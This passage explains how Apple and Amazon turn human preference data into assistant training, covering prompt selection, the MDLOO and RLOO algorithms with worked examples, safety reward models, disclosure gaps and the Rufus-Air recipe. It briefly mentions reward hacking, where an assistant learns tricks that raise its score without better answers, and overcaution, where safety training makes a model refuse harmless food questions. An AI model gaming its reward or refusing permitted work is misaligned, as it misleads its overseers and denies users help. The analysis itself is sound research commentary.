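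For overall helpfulness cohesion, the model converts the predicted rewards into helpfulness ratings and compares these with the grader's. If rewards of 1.5 and −1.0 for the two rice answers convert to "helpful" and "unhelpful", and the grader gave the same ratings, the labels are cohesive. If the rewards for both toasts convert to "helpful" but the grader rated the solemn one unhelpful, they aren't. Apple publishes neither the rating scale nor the conversion rule, so these numbers and labels are only illustrations.

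Both measures detect disagreement indirectly. The reward model's predictions reflect the judgements of many graders, so a label that departs from them may come from a mistake, an unusual taste, or a correct judgement on a subject where the model is weak. Selecting prompts by cohesion therefore favours those the reward model already handles well. That makes sense if the aim is trustworthy rewards, but the assistant gets less training where the reward model is weakest.

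As Apple defines them, both measures need labels from graders, so they can't be calculated directly for a prompt whose answers nobody has graded. Apple doesn't say whether it used the extra heads to estimate cohesion for such prompts or selected only from prompts that already had labels.

In the last step, Apple selects the prompts with the highest cohesion scores within their "semantic neighborhood", meaning among prompts with similar content. Suppose two questions about capital cities score 0.97 and 0.96, and two requests for a toast score 0.68 and 0.55. If Apple kept the two highest scores overall, it would keep both questions about capitals, and the assistant wouldn't be trained to write toasts. Keeping the best prompt in each neighbourhood would leave one of each. Apple doesn't say how large the neighbourhoods are, how it measures similarity or how many prompts it kept from each neighbourhood,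 so it's hard to tell how varied the selected prompts were.

### The reported gains

Apple reports that the selected prompts, which included several languages but no images, led to these gains:

| Test | What it measures | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | a judge model's opinion of answers to difficult requests | 4% |
| AlpacaEval | how often a judge model prefers the answer to GPT-4 Turbo's | 7% |
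| Agent Sandbox | apparently, tasks that require software tools | 10% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 7% |
| Math500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | 5% |
| Human graders | overall satisfaction in various locales | 1.3 to 2.0% |

The baseline was the previous version of Apple's text-only dataset, used to train a text-only model. Apple therefore compared the new prompts with an older set, rather than with a random sample from the pool they were selected from. The new set may also have been larger, more recent or more varied, and any of these differences could have raised the scores even if cohesion had no effect.

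It is also unclear whether the percentages are percentage points or relative changes. On Math500, a 5% gain would be 25 more correct answers if it is five percentage points, but only 15 if it is a relative gain from a starting score of 60%.

The human gains are small enough for sample size to matter. If graders were satisfied with about 75% of the old model's answers, Apple would need nearly 9,000 rated answers from each model to distinguish a rise of 1.3 points from chance, and about 3,750 for a rise of 2.0 points. Rating both models on the same prompts would reduce these numbers. Apple gives no sample size here, but its main human evaluation in 2024 used 1,393 prompts. The range Apple gives is positive throughout, and a rise in every reported locale is harder to attribute to chance than a rise in one.

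### What happens to subjective questions

The argument for prompt selection is that rewards on contested prompts are mostly noise, and training on noise wastes computation or teaches the assistant bad habits. Some evidence suggests that disagreement is often about small differences. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the verdicts of trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public on 209 pairs of answers. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite answers on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, only one group called a tie. If Apple's contested prompts are similar to the ones these groups disagreed on, it loses little by dropping them, because the answers hardly differ in quality. But the 209 pairs covered subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, where taste matters less than it does in writing a toast.

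Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If selection removes the prompts on which people's tastes differ, it removes some of the cases that only people can judge. Searching within neighbourhoods would protect whole topics, but not necessarily the open-ended prompts within them. Among requests for a toast, selection might keep "Write two lines thanking Anna for 30 years at the bakery" and drop "Write something nice for my dad's retirement", which leaves far more to taste.

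Whether that is a loss depends on why graders disagree. Standard RLHF treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, and on that assumption Apple throws away only noise. But if graders disagree because they want different things, Apple throws away information about its users. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says developers have to decide whether to preserve disagreement or average it out, and notes that technical reports often justify such decisions only partly or not at all. Apple's method steers the assistant's training away from disagreement, so it neither preserves it nor averages it out.

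There is a case for leaving out such prompts even when the disagreement is real. A reward model gives each answer one number, so training on the toast prompts would push every toast towards the taste of the majority. Without those prompts, the assistant might keep more of the variety it had after SFT. But habits it learns from uncontested prompts can carry over to toasts, and those habits may favour plain, safe answers. Apple reports nothing that would show which effect is stronger.

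Apple's figures don't show whether prompt selection made responses to subjective prompts worse. GPQA and Math500 questions have right answers, so their scores wouldn't reflect a decline in the quality of toasts. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval rely on a judge model, which may favor a narrower range of responses than people do. Human satisfaction is the best evidence that selection did no great harm, but an average can hide a loss. If a tenth of the evaluation prompts were subjective and satisfaction fell by 5 points on those while rising by 2.5 points on the rest, the overall gain would be 1.75 points, which is within Apple's range. Apple had human graders assess creative writing and brainstorming in its 2025 evaluations, but it doesn't break down the gain from prompt selection by category.

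A direct test would hold everything else constant. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows how to set one up for summaries. The researchers trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement between annotators, one had the lowest, and another had a balanced spread. They measured each reward model's accuracy on new comparisons and the quality of the summaries it helped to produce. To run a similar test on prompts, Apple would have to train one assistant on the most cohesive prompts from each neighbourhood and another on the same number chosen at random, then report human satisfaction separately for subjective questions. Its June 2026 post doesn't mention prompt selection.

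## Turning preferences into updates: Apple's reinforcement learning methods

Once Apple has a reward model and a set of prompts, it needs a rule for turning rewards into changes to the assistant. The rule it described in July 2024 is MDLOO, short for mirror descent with leave-one-out estimation. Like PPO, MDLOO works in rounds of writing, scoring and updating, and it uses several answers to each prompt. The leave-one-out step estimates how good each answer was, and mirror descent limits how much one round can change the assistant.

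### Judging an answer against the others

Suppose the assistant gives four answers to the question about rice left out overnight. The first says to throw the rice away and explains about the toxin, and it gets a reward of 2.0. The second says to throw it away but gives no reason (1.0), the third says it is probably best not to eat it (0.5), and the fourth says to eat it if it is steaming hot (−0.5). These rewards already include the penalty for straying from the SFT model.

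The simplest reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE, uses each reward directly as the strength of the update, so it would make the vague third answer more likely even though that answer is worse than the average of the four. The zero point of a reward model is also arbitrary, so the same four answers could have rewards of 102, 101, 100.5 and 99.5. REINFORCE would then push all four up by almost the same amount. Over a huge number of samples, the extra 100 makes no difference to the average update, but with four samples per prompt it adds noise that hides the useful differences between the answers.

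Apple therefore uses the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the average reward of all the answers the current model might give to that prompt. Nobody can calculate that average exactly, so Apple estimates it from the other answers in the batch. With $K$ answers to a prompt, the estimated advantage of answer number $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{(R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_K) - R_i}{K-1}$$

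where $R_i$ is that answer's reward after the penalty. The fraction is the leave-one-out baseline.

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away, with the reason | 2.0 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Throw it away | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Probably best not to eat it | 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| Eat it if steaming hot | −0.5 | 1.17 | −1.67 |

The vague answer now becomes less likely, and adding 100 to every reward would leave the last column unchanged.

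Lambert explains that leaving an answer's own reward out of the baseline keeps the estimated update exactly unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on the answer being scored. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the leave-one-out advantage equals $K/(K-1)$ times the difference between the answer's reward and the average reward of all $K$ answers. Here the average of all four rewards is 0.75, and subtracting it from each reward gives 1.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −1.25, which are three quarters of the numbers in the table. As long as every prompt gets the same number of answers, including an answer's own reward would mostly amount to taking smaller steps.

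Comparing answers to the same prompt probably matters more. Apple found that the leave-one-out baseline made training more stable and gave better results than using the raw reward or subtracting a running average. It publishes no figures, but a running average may do badly because of how the reward model is trained. Graders compare answers to one prompt at a time, so their choices don't determine how rewards for rice questions compare with rewards for retirement toasts. If rice answers score around 3 and toasts around −3, subtracting a running average near 0 would make every rice answer more likely, even the dangerous ones, and every toast less likely, even the charming ones.

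PPO usually gets its baseline from a value network, an additional model that learns to predict rewards. *Back to Basics* (2024) uses the leave-one-out method for RLHF and credits it to Kool and colleagues (2019). It likens the baseline to a value function without parameters, estimated afresh at each training step. Each sampled answer is a training example and also part of the baseline for the others. Developers save the memory and training of another network, but they have to generate several answers to each prompt. More answers make the baseline more accurate. If the rewards of sampled answers have a standard deviation of 1, a baseline built from three other answers is typically off by 0.58, and one built from eight others by 0.35. Apple doesn't say how many answers it sampled.

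Without a value network, Apple also treats the whole answer as a single action with a single advantage, instead of judging its parts. If the best rice answer contains one invented statistic, the update makes the statistic more likely along with the good advice. The assistant can unlearn the statistic only if other samples give the same advice without it and score higher.

### The mirror descent step

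Advantages describe the answers of the model that wrote them. If a round changes the assistant a great deal, the advantages no longer describe its behaviour, and further training on them may make it worse. Apple deals with this by adding a penalty to the objective for round $k$:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A_k(x,y)\big] - \gamma \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_k}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

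Here $\pi_{\theta_k}$ is the assistant at the start of the round and $\pi_\theta$ is the assistant being trained. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The setting $\gamma$ controls how heavily that distance is penalized.

The formula above follows *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (MDPO) by Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), which Apple cites for this step. The formula in Apple's appendix differs in one symbol, averaging the advantage over answers from the old model, $\pi_{\theta_k}$. This looks like a mistake, because the first term would then not depend on the new model, and leaving the model unchanged would be optimal. The gradient that Apple prints next also agrees with the formula above.

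To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that the four rice answers were the only ones the assistant could give, each with a probability of 0.25, and that the estimated advantages were correct. The exact solution to the objective would then be to multiply each old probability by $e^{A/\gamma}$ and rescale so that the results add up to 1.

| Answer | Advantage | Before | After, $\gamma = 10$ | After, $\gamma = 2$ |
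|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away, with the reason | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Throw it away | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Probably best not to eat it | −0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Eat it if steaming hot | −1.67 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Even with $\gamma$ at 2, the assistant doesn't switch entirely to the best answer. Switching entirely would raise the average advantage to 1.67, but the KL divergence would be 1.39 and the penalty 2.77, so the assistant would score higher by not changing at all.

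A real language model has far too many possible answers for an exact solution, so Apple climbs towards it with gradient steps. The direction of each step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\theta_k}}\!\left[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(y \mid x)} \, A_k(x,y) \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\nabla D_{\text{KL}}\big]$$

The ratio corrects for the fact that the old model wrote the answers. Tomar and colleagues point out that the two models are identical at the start of a round, so the ratio is 1 and the gradient of the KL divergence is zero. The penalty would therefore have no effect if their algorithm took only one step per round, so it takes several.

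PPO also takes several steps, but it limits them by clipping, which removes any gain in the objective from moving the ratio outside a band around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2. For an answer with an advantage of 1.67, the objective rises from 1.67 to 2.0 as the ratio goes from 1 to 1.2, and stays at 2.0 for any higher ratio. Tomar and colleagues note that this doesn't keep the ratio inside the band. An answer beyond the limit adds nothing to the gradient, but the other answers in the batch still change the shared parameters and can push its ratio further out. A KL penalty keeps growing with distance, so it pulls the model back.

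MDLOO has two KL penalties. The one weighted by $\beta$, inside the reward, keeps the assistant near the fixed SFT model throughout training. The one weighted by $\gamma$ limits only how far the assistant moves from its starting point in the current round, and that starting point changes each round. If $\beta$ were zero, small changes over a hundred rounds could take the assistant far from the SFT model.

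Apple reports that MDLOO worked better than PPO "in our setting", but gives no scores, model size or description of the PPO version it tried. If that version had a value network, the two methods differed in both the baseline and the limit on each step, and either could have produced the gain. Tomar and colleagues found that MDPO matched or beat PPO on continuous control tasks, such as making simulated robots walk. They also found that most of PPO's advantage over simpler methods came from code details such as reward scaling, which makes any comparison without the code hard to interpret. Their results are also hard to extend to text. Their models sample actions from bell curves, for which the KL divergence has a simple formula. There is no such formula for whole answers, and Apple doesn't explain how it estimated the KL penalty.

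### What Apple kept in 2025

In its July 2025 report, Apple wrote that it "continued to use" REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) as its main RLHF algorithm, citing *Back to Basics*. It applied RLOO after SFT to both the phone model and the server model. *Back to Basics* defines RLOO with the leave-one-out baseline but without anything like the $\gamma$ penalty. Apple's 2025 account of RLHF mentions neither MDLOO nor mirror descent.

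Apple therefore kept the baseline, but it is unclear whether it kept the mirror descent step. It may have used the better-known name for its own algorithm. The word "continued" slightly favours this, because in 2024 Apple had presented MDLOO, not plain RLOO, as its method. Apple may also have dropped the penalty and thought of what was left as the same algorithm. A third possibility follows from the catch that Tomar and colleagues described. With fresh answers and one gradient step per round, MDLOO and RLOO make exactly the same update, so moving from several steps to one would have turned MDLOO into RLOO without changing the formula.

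The $\beta$ penalty is also missing from the 2025 account. Lambert observes that such penalties have become less common as developers have moved towards rewards that a program can check, and that many developers turn them off. Apple was moving partly in that direction, but it still used a reward model for general prompts, where the penalty has a clear purpose. Apple's June 2026 post on its third generation names no algorithm, so it doesn't clarify whether Apple uses the penalty.

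### Rewards from a model and rewards from rules

The 2025 recipe had four groups of prompts. The reward model scored responses to text prompts in all languages and to general prompts with images. For mathematics, and for science and technology problems with images, a rule-based check compared the final answer with the correct one. Apple wanted the reward model to improve general qualities such as helpfulness and instruction following, and the rules to improve mathematical and visual reasoning. Training updated every parameter, including those in the part of the model that processes images. The data was 80% English and 20% multilingual, but Apple doesn't give the shares of the four groups.

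The leave-one-out baseline affects these two kinds of reward differently. Suppose a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1 and the others get −0.33 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the problem. A reward model almost never gives four answers the same score. If the assistant writes four equally good toasts, small errors in the reward model will still rank them, and the update will favour the one that came out on top by accident. The quality of the preference data matters so much in this recipe because the reward model's noise becomes training signal.

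The two kinds of reward also need a common scale. Under Apple's 2024 targets, the reward model would ideally score a significantly better answer 2.94 higher than the other. If a correct solution earned only 1 more than a wrong one, improvements in style could produce larger updates than correctness. Apple must have balanced the two, but it doesn't describe how.

### Writing answers and updating the model at the same time

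Reinforcement learning on a language model involves two very different jobs, writing answers and updating parameters. In a synchronous system they take turns, so the chips for one job wait while the other runs. Apple's 2025 system separates them:

1. Trajectory generators, which run many copies of the assistant, write answers to prompts and obtain a reward for each, from a remote reward model or a quick local check.
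2. They save the answers and rewards in a replay buffer, a shared store.
3. A policy updater takes batches from the buffer and updates the assistant.
4. From time to time the updater saves the new parameters to a parameter server, and the generators load them.

Apple can add generators without changing the updater and connect new sources of reward. It says the system supports code execution and judge models as reward sources, though neither appears among the four groups of prompts in the recipe.

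Apple reached similar model performance with 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less compute time than with an earlier synchronous system. The total saving depends on what "compute time" means. For example, if the old system ran 8 devices for 100 hours, it used 800 device-hours. If compute time means hours on the clock, the new system needs 5 devices for 25 hours, or 125 device-hours, a saving of 84%. If it means device-hours, the new system uses 200, which is 40 hours on 5 devices. Some of the saving may also have come from the faster software Apple used for writing answers, since Apple doesn't separate its effect from that of running both jobs at once.

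In an asynchronous system, the updater learns from answers that an older version of the assistant wrote. Small changes compound over a long answer. If updates make each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely, and the ratio in the MDLOO gradient would give it a very large weight. PPO, as developers normally use it on language models, avoids this multiplication by clipping the ratio for each token separately. Some limit on how far the model moves is therefore more important in an asynchronous system, which is evidence, though only circumstantial, that Apple kept a penalty or something like it in 2025.

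Apple's 2025 report doesn't state how old the answers could be. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also contributed to Apple's 2024 report, described a similar Apple system in *RLAX* that December. In most of their experiments, the generators loaded every 16th version of the model, and the trainer accepted answers up to 32 versions old. Their examples of supported algorithms include REINFORCE, PPO and several relatives of each, but not mirror descent. They also found that the ratio between the probabilities from two supposedly identical models often isn't exactly 1, because the generation and training software round numbers in a different order. RLAX recalculates the probabilities to remove most of this error.

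Zhou and colleagues tested the system on programming contests, without human preferences. They trained QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for 12 hours and 48 minutes on 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, and the share of problems it solved within eight attempts rose by 12.8%. This is good evidence that training on somewhat old answers can work when tests decide the reward. It may work less well with a reward model, which their experiment didn't test.

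### How much of this is Apple's own

Almost every part of MDLOO has a published source, and Apple names most of them. The penalized reward comes from 2022 RLHF work by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, the baseline from Kool and colleagues by way of *Back to Basics*, and the step from MDPO. Penalizing KL divergence is not unusual either. Tomar and colleagues note that the original 2017 PPO paper already included versions with a KL penalty, which developers seldom used because the paper had found that they did worse than clipping. *Mirror Learning* (2022) compares a KL-penalized PPO with MDPO, and the main difference between their penalties is the direction of the KL divergence. MDPO's penalty, which Apple adopted, is largest when the new model starts giving answers that the old one almost never gave. The reverse penalty is largest when the new model stops giving answers that used to be common.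 Apple's choice suits RLHF because a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers.

Apple's contribution was to combine the two halves of the algorithm. Each half has few possible choices, and other researchers have tried similar combinations. For example, LOOP, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues, combines the leave-one-out baseline with PPO's clipping. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* uses LOOP to train agents.

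| Method | Baseline for an answer or action | Limit on each round |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (2017) | value network | clipped ratio |
| MDPO (2020) | estimate for each step of a task | KL penalty |
| RLOO (2024) | other answers to the same prompt | none |
| MDLOO (Apple, 2024) | other answers to the same prompt | KL penalty |
| LOOP (2025) | other answers to the same prompt | clipped ratio |

Lambert adds that the baseline in GRPO, a method many developers use to train reasoning models, is close to RLOO's. Zhou and colleagues mention StreamRL, which is asynchronous like Apple's 2025 system and lets the trainer work with answers from one model version back.

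An engineer with a working RLOO program could probably add Apple's penalty in an afternoon. Reproducing Apple's results would be much harder because Apple doesn't publish the number of prompts or answers per round, the number of gradient steps, or the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Most importantly, it doesn't release the reward model.

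## Human-annotated alignment data in Amazon's Nova reports

Amazon has published far less than Apple about the human judgements behind its models. The first Nova report, from December 2024, has six sentences about them, two on training in general and four on safety.

Two general sentences cover the fine-tuning of Nova Pro, Lite and Micro, the models that write text. After pre-training, these models went through repeated stages of fine-tuning, which included SFT on instruction-demonstration pairs and training a reward model on human preference data. Finally, the models learned from human preferences through methods such as DPO and PPO, to match those preferences "in both quality and responsibility".

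This wording could mean that Amazon used DPO and PPO one after the other on each model, or DPO for some models and PPO for others. Running DPO first could let PPO correct mistakes that the stored pairs didn't cover, whereas after PPO the model's answers might no longer have resembled the stored pairs used for DPO. "Methods like" could also include algorithms that Amazon doesn't name.

Amazon doesn't give the number of comparisons or annotators. It doesn't say which models wrote the answers that people compared, or whether annotators recorded how much better one answer was, as Apple's did. It also doesn't say whether people wrote the demonstrations for SFT. Nova Canvas, which makes images, and Nova Reel, which makes videos, went through pre-training and fine-tuning. For these two models, Amazon mentions human preferences only in its tests of the finished versions.

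### Safety demonstrations and a second reward model

Amazon groups its goals for responsible AI (RAI) into eight dimensions. Five concern what a model writes: safety, fairness, veracity and robustness, controllability, and privacy and security. Amazon used both SFT and RLHF for these five.

For SFT, Amazon created single-turn and multi-turn "RAI demonstrations" in several languages. It then ran "helpfulness/harmfulness studies" to decide how much of each kind of data to include. The mix matters because safety examples can make a model too cautious. A model trained on many refusals about spoiled food may also refuse to say how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, while one trained on too few may tell people to eat rice that could make them ill. Amazon has not published the mix it chose or the results of the studies.

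Amazon writes, "We collected human preference data to be used as inputs to RLHF training", and ends the sentence with "where we also provided an RAI-specific reward model". Since this is in the section on responsible AI (RAI), the data probably included comparisons made for safety. But the sentence would also fit a single pool of comparisons from which Amazon trained two reward models.

A safety reward model gives each answer a second score, so the company needs a rule for combining the two. Suppose the general reward model gives 1.0 to the answer "throw the rice away" and 1.6 to a friendlier answer that recommends eating it steaming hot. The safety reward model gives them 1.5 and −2.0. One rule is to multiply the safety score by a weight and add it to the general score.

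| Weight on the safety score | "Throw it away" | "Steaming hot" | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | −0.40 | throw it away |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.60 | throw it away |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.40 | steaming hot |

The dangerous answer wins whenever the weight is below about 0.17. Another possible rule is to ignore the general score if the safety score falls below some minimum, so that a high general score can't make up for dangerous advice. Amazon doesn't say which rule it used. Under either rule, having two models instead of one lets engineers change the balance between helpfulness and caution without collecting new labels.

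In the last of the four safety sentences, Amazon describes collecting "semantically similar examples" for each area of risk where tests or red teaming had found faults, to use in later rounds of SFT and RLHF. If a red-teamer got the model to say that rice left out overnight was safe to eat, similar examples might involve pasta left on the counter or chicken left in a warm car. Training only on the original prompt could correct the answer about rice without correcting the others.

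Amazon gives more numbers for red teaming than for training. Its red team developed over 300 techniques, and ActiveFence, which Amazon hired, wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. It is unknown how many of these led to training examples.

### Nova Premier, Nova 2 and the Nova 2 Lite service card

Amazon (2025) published the card for Nova Premier, then its most capable model, on 30 April 2025 as an addendum to the first report. The card describes Amazon's approach to responsible AI as "similar" to the earlier one and mentions post-training only in a list of development stages. It does not describe SFT, preference data, reward models, DPO or PPO, but Amazon's later answers to Stanford University confirm that these carried over.

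In the main text of the Nova 2 report of December 2025, Amazon again calls its approach to responsible AI similar to that of previous launches and doesn't describe how it trained the models. It is harder to assume this time that the training changed little. Nova Pro scored 7.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Nova 2 Pro scored 92.3%. Nova 2 Pro can also reason at length before it answers. Other developers have produced such gains mainly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and Amazon may have done the same. Human preferences could then have had a smaller part in Nova 2's training than in Nova's, but Amazon reports nothing about their role.

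The only statement about human feedback for the Nova 2 generation is in a service card, a document in which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains a model's uses and limits to customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), the company uses SFT and RLHF to align the model more closely with "our design goals". The first Nova report gave the aim as alignment with human preferences. The new phrase may just be standard wording for service cards, but it is arguably more accurate, since annotators who follow a company's guidelines apply its goals as well as their own taste.

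| Topic | Nova (December 2024) | Nova Premier card (April 2025) | Nova 2 report, main text (December 2025) | Nova 2 Lite service card (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | on instruction-demonstration pairs | not mentioned | not mentioned | named, without its data |
| Human preference data | for a reward model and RLHF | not mentioned | not mentioned | implied by "RLHF" |
| Safety reward model | yes | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
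| DPO and PPO | both | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Use of red-team findings | in later SFT and RLHF rounds | to improve the model before launch | to refine the models before release | to improve the model, in general terms |

Amazon appears not to have published a Nova technical report in 2026, but it has a public summary of the training data for Nova 2 Lite, last updated on 27 July 2026. In *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an outside evaluation dated 4 August, AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a score of 100 for completeness and 60 for correctness.

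### Amazon's answers to Stanford

Amazon's fullest account of its human data since 2024 is in its answers to a questionnaire for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the index and scores each answer 0 or 1. The answers in CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, are mainly about Nova Premier.

| Question | Amazon's answer | Score |
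|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | pre-training, SFT, reward model, then DPO and PPO | 1 |
| Aim of each stage | one for each, including the reward model's loss | 1 |
| Which safety measures address which risks | includes a safety reward model and its source of labels | 1 |
| Sources of new human data | three uses of the data, but no source | 0 |
| Instructions to the people who produce it | not public, though guidelines exist | 0 |
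| Their pay, location and protections | not public | 0 |
| Effect of the safety measures | no answer | 0 |

The stages are the same as in the first Nova report, so Amazon did use human preference data for Nova Premier. The one new detail is that Amazon trains the reward model by minimising "a pairwise cross-entropy loss", the ordinary reward model loss, which works on pairs of answers. Amazon's annotators therefore either chose between two answers or produced something that engineers could turn into pairs, such as a ranking of four answers, which yields six pairs. The term would also fit Apple's loss with soft labels, so we can't tell from it whether Amazon recorded how strong each preference was.

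Asked where its human data comes from, Amazon instead listed three things it does with it:

- Reward modeling, in which it trains models to understand human preferences "using techniques like" DPO and PPO.
- RLHF, for which it collects preference data to show models which outputs are most helpful and appropriate.
- Red teaming, in which experts in various fields look for weaknesses.

The first entry is mistaken, because DPO needs no reward model and PPO uses one that already exists. Amazon's answer about training stages correctly places DPO and PPO after the reward model, so the mistake is probably in how someone summarised the process. The first two entries also describe the same kind of data, since the comparisons that train a reward model also guide RLHF. The list leaves out example answers for SFT, although elsewhere in the questionnaire Amazon includes "human creation/ annotation" among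 its ways of acquiring data.

Stanford gave this answer 0 because it explains the function of the data and not its origin. Amazon came closer to naming a source in another answer, where it says the safety reward model learned from "internally annotated data". This goes beyond the first report, in which Amazon says only that an internal annotation team wrote safety tests. The phrase suggests that Amazon's own staff, or contractors working under its direction, judged the safety comparisons. It doesn't cover the general preference data, which could have come from the same team, an outside firm or both. Amazon also told Stanford that no third party has direct access to its training data. That statement would be odd if an outside firm had labeled much of the data, but Amazon may have been thinking of researchers who ask to inspect it.

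When asked about its annotation instructions, Amazon replied that it doesn't publish them but does "state publicly that we create guidelines that are used to train annotators". The closest match in the first Nova report describes a test in which people compared images from Nova Canvas with those from rival models. Amazon hired an outside vendor for that test and wrote guidelines to train the vendor's annotators. So the guidelines that Amazon has publicly acknowledged may be for evaluating images and videos rather than for labeling the text models' preference data. The annotators who labeled that data almost certainly had guidelines too, because they couldn't otherwise have applied five dimensions of responsible AI consistently.

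The missing instructions matter because they determine what a preference label means. The leaked Apple guidelines, for example, counted news about Apple as a potential harm, and nobody outside Amazon can check whether its annotators had a similar rule about Amazon or its products.

Stanford would have given Amazon the point on the pay question if it had disclosed the amount, any country with at least 25% of the workers, and their labor protections, or had said it didn't know these things. Amazon replied only that it doesn't disclose them. It also gave no results from safety tests before and after training, so there is no public figure for how much its safety preference data changed Nova's behaviour.

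### Conversations on nova.amazon.com

People who use Nova may also give Amazon human data that it doesn't commission. Businesses mostly reach the models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, and individuals can try them on nova.amazon.com.

AWS says it doesn't use customers' inputs or model outputs to train Bedrock models, including Nova 2 Lite. Amazon told Stanford the same and added that Nova's developers can't see usage data from Bedrock. According to the service card, some of its content doesn't apply to models on nova.amazon.com, so visitors to that site can't rely on the card's statement about training.

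Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it stores people's conversations on nova.amazon.com on its own servers. It uses them to enforce its terms and to run and improve its services, among which it counts its AI models. As Amazon describes them, the terms allow it to use these conversations to improve its models, and its developers have access to the data. Amazon hasn't said whether it trains on the conversations, and Stanford scored the answer 0 partly for this reason. A company can improve a model without training on conversations, for instance by counting the topics users complain about. Stanford also found it unclear how Amazon removes a person's data from its models after a deletion request. Apple, by contrast, says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' interactions with its products.

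Visitors can also rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. This rating is more like one of Apple's single-sided grades than a comparison. Amazon could pair an answer rated thumbs up with one rated thumbs down, but only if both responded to the same prompt, and visitors rarely enter identical prompts.

The two sources also measure different things. A hungry visitor might give a thumbs up to the advice to eat the rice steaming hot because that is what he hoped to hear, while a paid annotator with safety guidelines would mark it down. But the visitor has a real question, whereas the annotator may be working from an invented prompt. Even the visitors' questions may be a poor sample of everyday use, because Amazon's (2026) guide to its models presents the site as a place for experiments, such as testing how a model behaves or trying out agents.

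### A detailed recipe from Amazon staff

In September 2026, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the training of a different model in much more detail. Its 22 authors all contributed while at Amazon. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model from another developer, and don't present the result as part of the Nova family.

The researchers' eight-stage recipe starts with SFT, continues with six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools, and ends with RLHF. They put RLHF last because a learned reward model is especially easy to exploit, and a short final stage gives the assistant less time to learn tricks that raise its score without improving its answers.

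They commissioned no new human annotation at any stage. For the RLHF stage, they used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. They removed records with missing, empty or otherwise faulty answers and scored the rest with the reward model.

| Dataset | Original pairs | Pairs after filtering | Average reward, preferred answers | Average reward, rejected answers |
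|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 |

The preferred answers score higher on average in all three. Chang and colleagues warn against comparing scores between datasets, because Bradley-Terry rewards have no common zero point. The averages therefore show only that the reward model's scores tend to match people's choices, not that the answers in HH-RLHF are bad.

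Chang and colleagues trained on the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that remained after filtering. Training on the unfiltered prompts damaged coding and instruction following. HelpSteer3 has more varied tasks, but the reward model couldn't score them reliably, and the assistant got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. Prompts that required complex instructions or tools failed for a similar reason. These results fit Apple's decision to choose prompts on which its reward model and its graders agreed, but the support is modest because Chang and colleagues give no scores for the failed runs.

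The researchers used the human choices in HH-RLHF only to study the dataset, not to train the assistant. For training, they took the dataset's prompts and had the reward model score new answers. Human preferences could influence the assistant only through whatever data Skywork's developers had used to train the reward model. When people at Amazon write "RLHF", they can therefore mean training with no human labels of their own, and Chang and colleagues say so explicitly. For Nova, Amazon says that it did collect human preferences.

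The reward model's scores were noisy, and answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming more useful. The group therefore lowered the reward of overlong answers, but only when that reward was positive. On difficult Arena-Hard prompts, the win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 83.06% to 89.05%. On creative writing, it rose from 38.56% to 52.97%, still below the 60.3% reached by the version of GLM-4.5-Air that the base model's developer had trained further. The other scores the group monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

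| | Nova | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for SFT | no number or named datasets | 9.01 million, from 17 named public datasets |
| Preference data | no number | three named datasets, with sizes before and after filtering |
| Reward model | one trained on human preferences and one for safety, neither released | one open model |
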